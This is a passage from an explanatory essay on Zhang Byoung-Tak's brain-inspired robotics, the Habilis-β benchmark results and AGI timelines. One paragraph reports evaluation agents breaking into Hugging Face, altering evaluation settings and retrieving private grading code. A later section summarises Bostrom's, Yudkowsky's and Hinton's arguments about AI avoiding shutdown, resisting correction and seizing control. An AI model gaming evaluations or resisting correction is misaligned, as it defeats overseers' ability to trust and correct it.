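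*Habilis-β* (2026) describes one of the company's models in detail. In it, a ready-made vision-language model processes camera images and an instruction in words, and a second network refines random noise into a short sequence of movements. The robot carries out part of the sequence, looks again and generates the next one, so it perceives and acts in a loop.

The model first learns from "play", teleoperated recordings with no set task, full of picking things up, dropping them and trying again. It then trains on about ten hours of a person repeating the target job without resetting the scene. Recordings in most robot datasets stop at the first success, so they leave out the mess that builds up through repetition. Continuous recordings include it, which directly addresses the problem of accumulating errors from the banana example. Finally, the engineers speed up the parts of each movement where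 the robot isn't touching anything.

They tested the model for an hour at a time on a humanoid that had to take objects from two bins and drop them into boxes on a moving conveyor. They also tested π0.5, a model from Physical Intelligence, and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, each with ordinary training data and with the company's own.

| Model | Training data | Tasks per hour | Seconds between human interventions | Success rate |
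|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Ordinary | 19 | 46.1 | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and continuous | 79 | 94.6 | 67.5% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Ordinary | 33 | 53.7 | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and continuous | 63 | 78.2 | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous, sped up | 124 | 137.4 | 82.7% |

The data alone raised π0.5 from 19 tasks an hour to 79, closing more than half the gap to Habilis-β. In simulation, Habilis-β without the speeding-up completed 250.5 tasks an hour, against 207.1 for π0.5 with the same kind of data. The speeding-up raised Habilis-β to 572.6. So the company's advantage comes much more from well-chosen recordings and faster movement than from the design of its network. Even the best system needed a person's help about every two and a quarter minutes.

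A later model, Habilis Brain 0, seems steadier. Besides the long run of warehouse picks, 진 (2026) reports in *투모로로보틱스, 로봇 파운데이션 모델 '하빌리스 브레인 0' 공개* that a robot running the model could recover when it dropped an object or the object moved.

### Resemblance or scale

The obvious objection to Zhang's programme is that AI has advanced by another route. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own ideas about thinking into their programs, only to be beaten by general methods that could use more computing power. Language models have since advanced through such methods too.

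Zhang's own account of the field's progress is close to Sutton's. In June 2026 he told 진 that neural networks had taken off when they did because the internet supplied data, computers became more powerful, and deep learning provided the algorithm. His explanation did not include infant development or the fifteen principles.

Deep learning drew partly on ideas from the brain. The first artificial neurons, in 1943, were simplified models of real ones, and work on the visual cortex inspired the networks that first made computer vision practical. Zhang could point to this history in reply, and they did tell 진 that neural networks need to process information in parallel, as the brain does. But the history only supports borrowing loosely from the brain. AIIS complains that current AI bears "little resemblance to human brains", and if that is right, its successes can't be evidence that more resemblance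 is needed.

A better argument for Zhang's view is how little data people need. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while large language models train on trillions. This hardly matters for text, because the internet has plenty, but robots have no comparable supply of data. Xiaomi trained a 2026 robot model on over 100,000 hours of recorded real-world movement, according to the reference list of *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026). A two-year-old who has been awake for twelve hours a day has had fewer than 9,000 hours of experience, and can already pick up most things in a kitchen. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently the child learns, since part of the child's ability comes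 from evolution, as Zhang pointed out to ETNews. Still, it suggests that there is a much more efficient way to learn movement than the one robot companies use.

Imitating children isn't necessarily the way to find it. Many entrants in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, gave their models easier material before harder material, roughly as a child gets it, but the organisers reported that this was largely unsuccessful. The best entries improved the network's design instead.

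Sutton's lesson counts against some of Zhang's ideas, such as building Piaget's stages or a particular arrangement of memories into a machine, but not against the perception–action cycle, because learning from the results of one's own actions is about as general as a method can be. Sutton and Zhang agree on this point. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, which works in this way, and in a 2025 essay he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, argued that AI would have to learn mainly from its own experience.

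A "physical GPT", Zhang's phrase for a foundation model for the physical world, takes most of its method from language models. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) traces the approach to two earlier systems, RT-1, which scaled up learning by imitation, and RT-2, which added pretraining on images and text from the web. Habilis-β combines both methods. It keeps the body and the loop of perceiving and acting from Zhang's programme, but drops most of the learning that was meant to be infant-like. In the company's play data, a person decides what to grab next and the model copies the result, whereas a baby makes that decision itself.

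The learning also takes place outside the robot. *Tomorrow Robotics and Rainbow Robotics Partner on Physical AI Technology* (Shin, 2026) quotes Zhang as saying in July 2026 that applying AI to real robots to "repeatedly collect data and improve performance is crucial". This is a kind of perception–action cycle, but a company's engineers gather the recordings and retrain the model. At the university, SNU Biointelligence Lab still lists the older goals of lifelong adaptation and self-motivated AI among its aims.

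For now, the physical GPT replaces the brain-inspired theory of how learning should work but keeps the theory of where it should happen. The company's engineers expect more and better data, hardware and foundation-model training to narrow the gap between Habilis-β and people, which is Sutton's lesson applied to robots. But they also plan to give their robots a sense of touch and the ability to correct recurring mistakes while working. Zhang's 2012 principles already called for machines that combine many senses and never stop learning.

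## Whether and when Zhang expects AGI

Zhang plainly thinks AGI is possible. Human-level AI is the stated aim of Zhang's research, and the six-level scale has a level above it. It is much harder to tell when Zhang expects AGI, since Zhang does not seem to have named a year and most of the remarks on timing are only a sentence or two long.

### The 2021 chart

Zhang comes closest to a forecast in the chart at the end of the February 2021 slides. It shows AI's agency, roughly how much a system decides for itself, growing over time, on an axis from 1980 to 2050. The chart's labels include narrow AI, AI with deep learning, brain-like AI, human-level AI, superhuman AI and "Free Will".

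The chart's axis ends at 2050, so Zhang could apparently imagine both human-level and superhuman AI around the middle of the century. The chart is poor evidence for anything more exact, because Zhang adapted it from Yudkowsky and Wood, so the dates may be partly theirs, and the slides give no probabilities or reasons for the dates.

The slide on generations of machine learning is a little more informative. Zhang gives the first two generations twenty years each, up to 2020, and leaves the "next generation" without an end date. He lists recursive self-improvement and learning by doing under that generation. If the next generation also lasted twenty years, it would end in about 2040, but these are round numbers and real progress has been less regular. In June 2026 Zhang told 진 that the field's great leap came around 2012, in the middle of the second generation.

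### How fast AI moves

Lee reports in *Do Not Fear the AI Era* that Zhang said in June 2020 it was "only a matter of time" before AI matched or surpassed people in specific fields. Zhang expected physical work, such as cleaning toilets, to take considerably longer because the hardware had to develop too. Both predictions have held up well. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, while robots still struggle in unfamiliar homes.

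Zhang was more optimistic at the AI institute's anniversary symposium that December. Zhang pointed out that AlphaGo could neither look at the board nor place a stone, but said it would "not be long" before robots had both a brain and a body. ETNews reported that the institute had designed laboratories to resemble homes, where robots would practise chores around the clock. Zhang's prediction is too vague to test, but it does not contradict the June interview, since a robot could have a brain and a body for years before it could clean a bathroom properly.

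The later Seoul National University interview covers the poor record of earlier AI predictions. Early researchers expected AI to beat people at chess within 10 to 20 years, but it took 47, presumably counting from 1950, when Claude Shannon published a paper on programming a computer to play chess, to 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Go was supposed to be harder, yet AI mastered it quickly once programs could learn from experience. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that Go might take another hundred years, but it took 19. These errors in both directions are a good reason not to trust a confident date for AGI.

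The interview also includes a prediction that it "will not be easy to accelerate the evolution of AI". The passage mixes Zhang's words with the interviewer's summary, so the wording may not be Zhang's, and it gives no reason for the prediction. Zhang's views on learning suggest one. If a machine has to learn from experience in the real world, it can practise picking up cups only as fast as it can physically pick them up. But this limit is less strict than it seems, because a thousand robots can practise at once and share what they learn, and simulators run faster than real time.

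Zhang's firmest statement on pace, the June 2026 comparison of the last ten years with the previous sixty, is about the past and doesn't imply that the next ten will be as fast. Zhang credits the leap partly to data from the internet. By the same reasoning, physical AI could advance more slowly than language models did, at least until companies have collected enough data.

### The scale in 2026

Zhang's examples show roughly where AI stood on the scale in 2021. Those for levels 2 and 3 were techniques that engineers already used. The example for level 4 was BabyMind, Zhang's own unfinished project, and the examples for the top two levels were pictures of robots.

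AI has now clearly passed level 2, at which it writes its own algorithms. It writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents at Anthropic that reduced ten measurable kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This work goes well beyond Zhang's example of neural architecture search, in which people decide what kinds of design the software may try.

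AI has reached part of level 3, at which it generates its own training data. In *Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a language model invented programming problems, solved them and learned from the results, while a separate program ran the code to check the answers. But Zhang also put continual learning at this level, and companies usually don't update a model's network between versions. Also, no current system can carry out every command, as a genie should, if the commands include housework.

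Whether any system has reached level 4 depends on what counts as revising an objective. *Eureka* (Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write and revise the scoring functions for training simulated robots. Its functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But GPT-4 was changing another system's objective, and people had decided what counted as success. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, 2024) came closer with a model that graded its own answers and then trained on the grades, although people still wrote the grading instructions.

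AI agents have misbehaved in alarming ways, but this probably isn't the self-reflection Zhang had in mind. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR (August 2026) found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also reported, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *AI #195*, that five agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. These agents seem to have been pursuing a good score by means nobody had approved, though one could argue that they had replaced the intended goal with one of their own.

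Recursive self-improvement does not fit the scale well. Zhang put it at level 4, but AI companies have started on something like it with systems that belong at lower levels. If AI writes the code and runs the experiments for the next model, it can speed up its own development even while people choose every objective. This undercuts the prediction that AI's evolution will be hard to accelerate.

How much AI speeds up research is uncertain, partly because models are still poor judges of research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. When Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. For now, deciding what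 is worth doing is one of the things AI does worst, which gives some support to Zhang's idea of putting purposes near the top.

Level 5 still looks distant, especially for robots. Wang Xingxing, chairman of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in August 2026 that humanoid robots worked less well than people and needed retraining for every new task, as 설 (2026) reports in *中 유니트리 회장 "휴머노이드 최대 과제는 범용화 능력"*. Unitree has been testing robots on car production lines since 2024. For Wang, a "ChatGPT moment" would come when a robot could do about 80% of the tasks people gave it by voice or text in a place it had not trained in. That robot would still count as a genie on Zhang's scale, because it would be following instructions.

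The scale ranks AI by autonomy, so it is a poor guide to how soon AI will transform science or the economy. AI could transform either once it reaches level 3.

### Other people's dates

Other forecasters do give dates, though for different events. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Dilmegani's *AGI/Singularity* compiles 10,000 predictions from researchers, entrepreneurs and online communities. The brain scientist Kim Dae-sik gave a forecast on a Korean television show, according to Financial News' *You Should Use Honorifics with ChatGPT* (2026).

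| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if this century |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median superforecaster | The same | 2047, if this century |
| Dilmegani's compilation | AI matches human cognitive abilities across all tasks | Late 2020s to early 2030s |
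| Kim Dae-sik | AI could gain autonomy | 2029 to 2031 |
| Wang Xingxing | Humanoid robot industry takes off | 2028 to 2036 |

The institute's survey is the most careful of these, but its milestone differs from Zhang's. It leaves out physical work, which Zhang expects to take longest, so human-level AI in Zhang's sense could come later than the survey's dates. On the other hand, it requires AI to beat excellent professionals in every desk job, while Zhang's robot would only have to do about as well as an ordinary person. The panel answered before the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 and might give earlier dates now.

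Kim's forecast is closest to Zhang's test because it concerns autonomy, but a remark on an entertainment programme is weak evidence. Wang's forecast is about robots, and Wang has an obvious interest in a boom. Unitree had gone public the day before the speech, and its shares had risen 460%.

### Evolving together

Zhang expects people and AI to "evolve together". In the Seoul National University interview, Zhang argues that AI evolves slowly, and that if nobody can easily speed it up, people will change along with it. Zhang expects those who shut AI out to fall behind, while others use it as a tool for more valuable work. Zhang also expects AI to become mundane, though with "more surprises to come". In June 2023, according to Asia Economy's *Voices of AI Experts in Academia*, Zhang predicted that AI would become a tool for every task and academic field, and perhaps a basic school subject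 like Korean or mathematics.

Zhang's 2020 statement that "there is no need to fear AI" was about jobs. Cars put coachmen out of work, Zhang told Lee, but they also created work for factory staff, salespeople, road builders and the officials who wrote the rules. Zhang expected repetitive jobs to go first, and thought unpopular work that AI could not do, such as sanitation, would become well paid. Zhang did not expect the change to go smoothly, and wanted South Korea to prepare as Germany had with its "Labor 4.0" plan, so that employers and workers could settle conflicts over AI.

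These arguments don't apply to a level 5 machine, which adjusts its own purposes and mission. Zhang uses the label "tool" for level 1. Cars changed what people did for a living but never had plans of their own. The argument from slow change is also weaker now that AI does some of the research used to improve AI.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky, whose terms Zhang borrowed, worried about this kind of machine. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a highly intelligent AI could have almost any final goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. The makers of a sovereign might have only one chance to get its goals right, because it could resist correction afterwards. Yudkowsky warned in a 2008 paper that an AI able to improve itself might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability very quickly, leaving people no time to adapt. In 2025 he and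 Nate Soares published a book on the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies much of the progress Zhang celebrates, is also alarmed. In a December 2023 interview in The Asia Business Daily, *There Is a 50% Chance That AI Surpassing Humans Will Seize Control*, he gave a 50% chance that AI would surpass human intelligence within 5 to 20 years and a 50% chance that it would then seize control, which makes the overall chance of a takeover about one in four.

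Zhang does not seem to have published an answer to such warnings, though he probably knows the literature, given how much the scale borrows from both writers.

Level 5 also raises a difficulty, because Zhang wants a machine that changes its purposes. Bostrom expected an intelligent agent to protect its final goals, since a future self with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Giving a Level 5 machine good purposes at the start would not be enough, because it might later drop them. People's purposes change too, but families and societies have some influence over how. Zhang could argue that a machine that learned by growing up among people, as BabyMind was meant to, would acquire purposes people could accept. In the university interview, Zhang urges AI researchers to start from a deep understanding of humans, but that is advice about how to study intelligence. A machine could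 understand people very well without sharing their aims.
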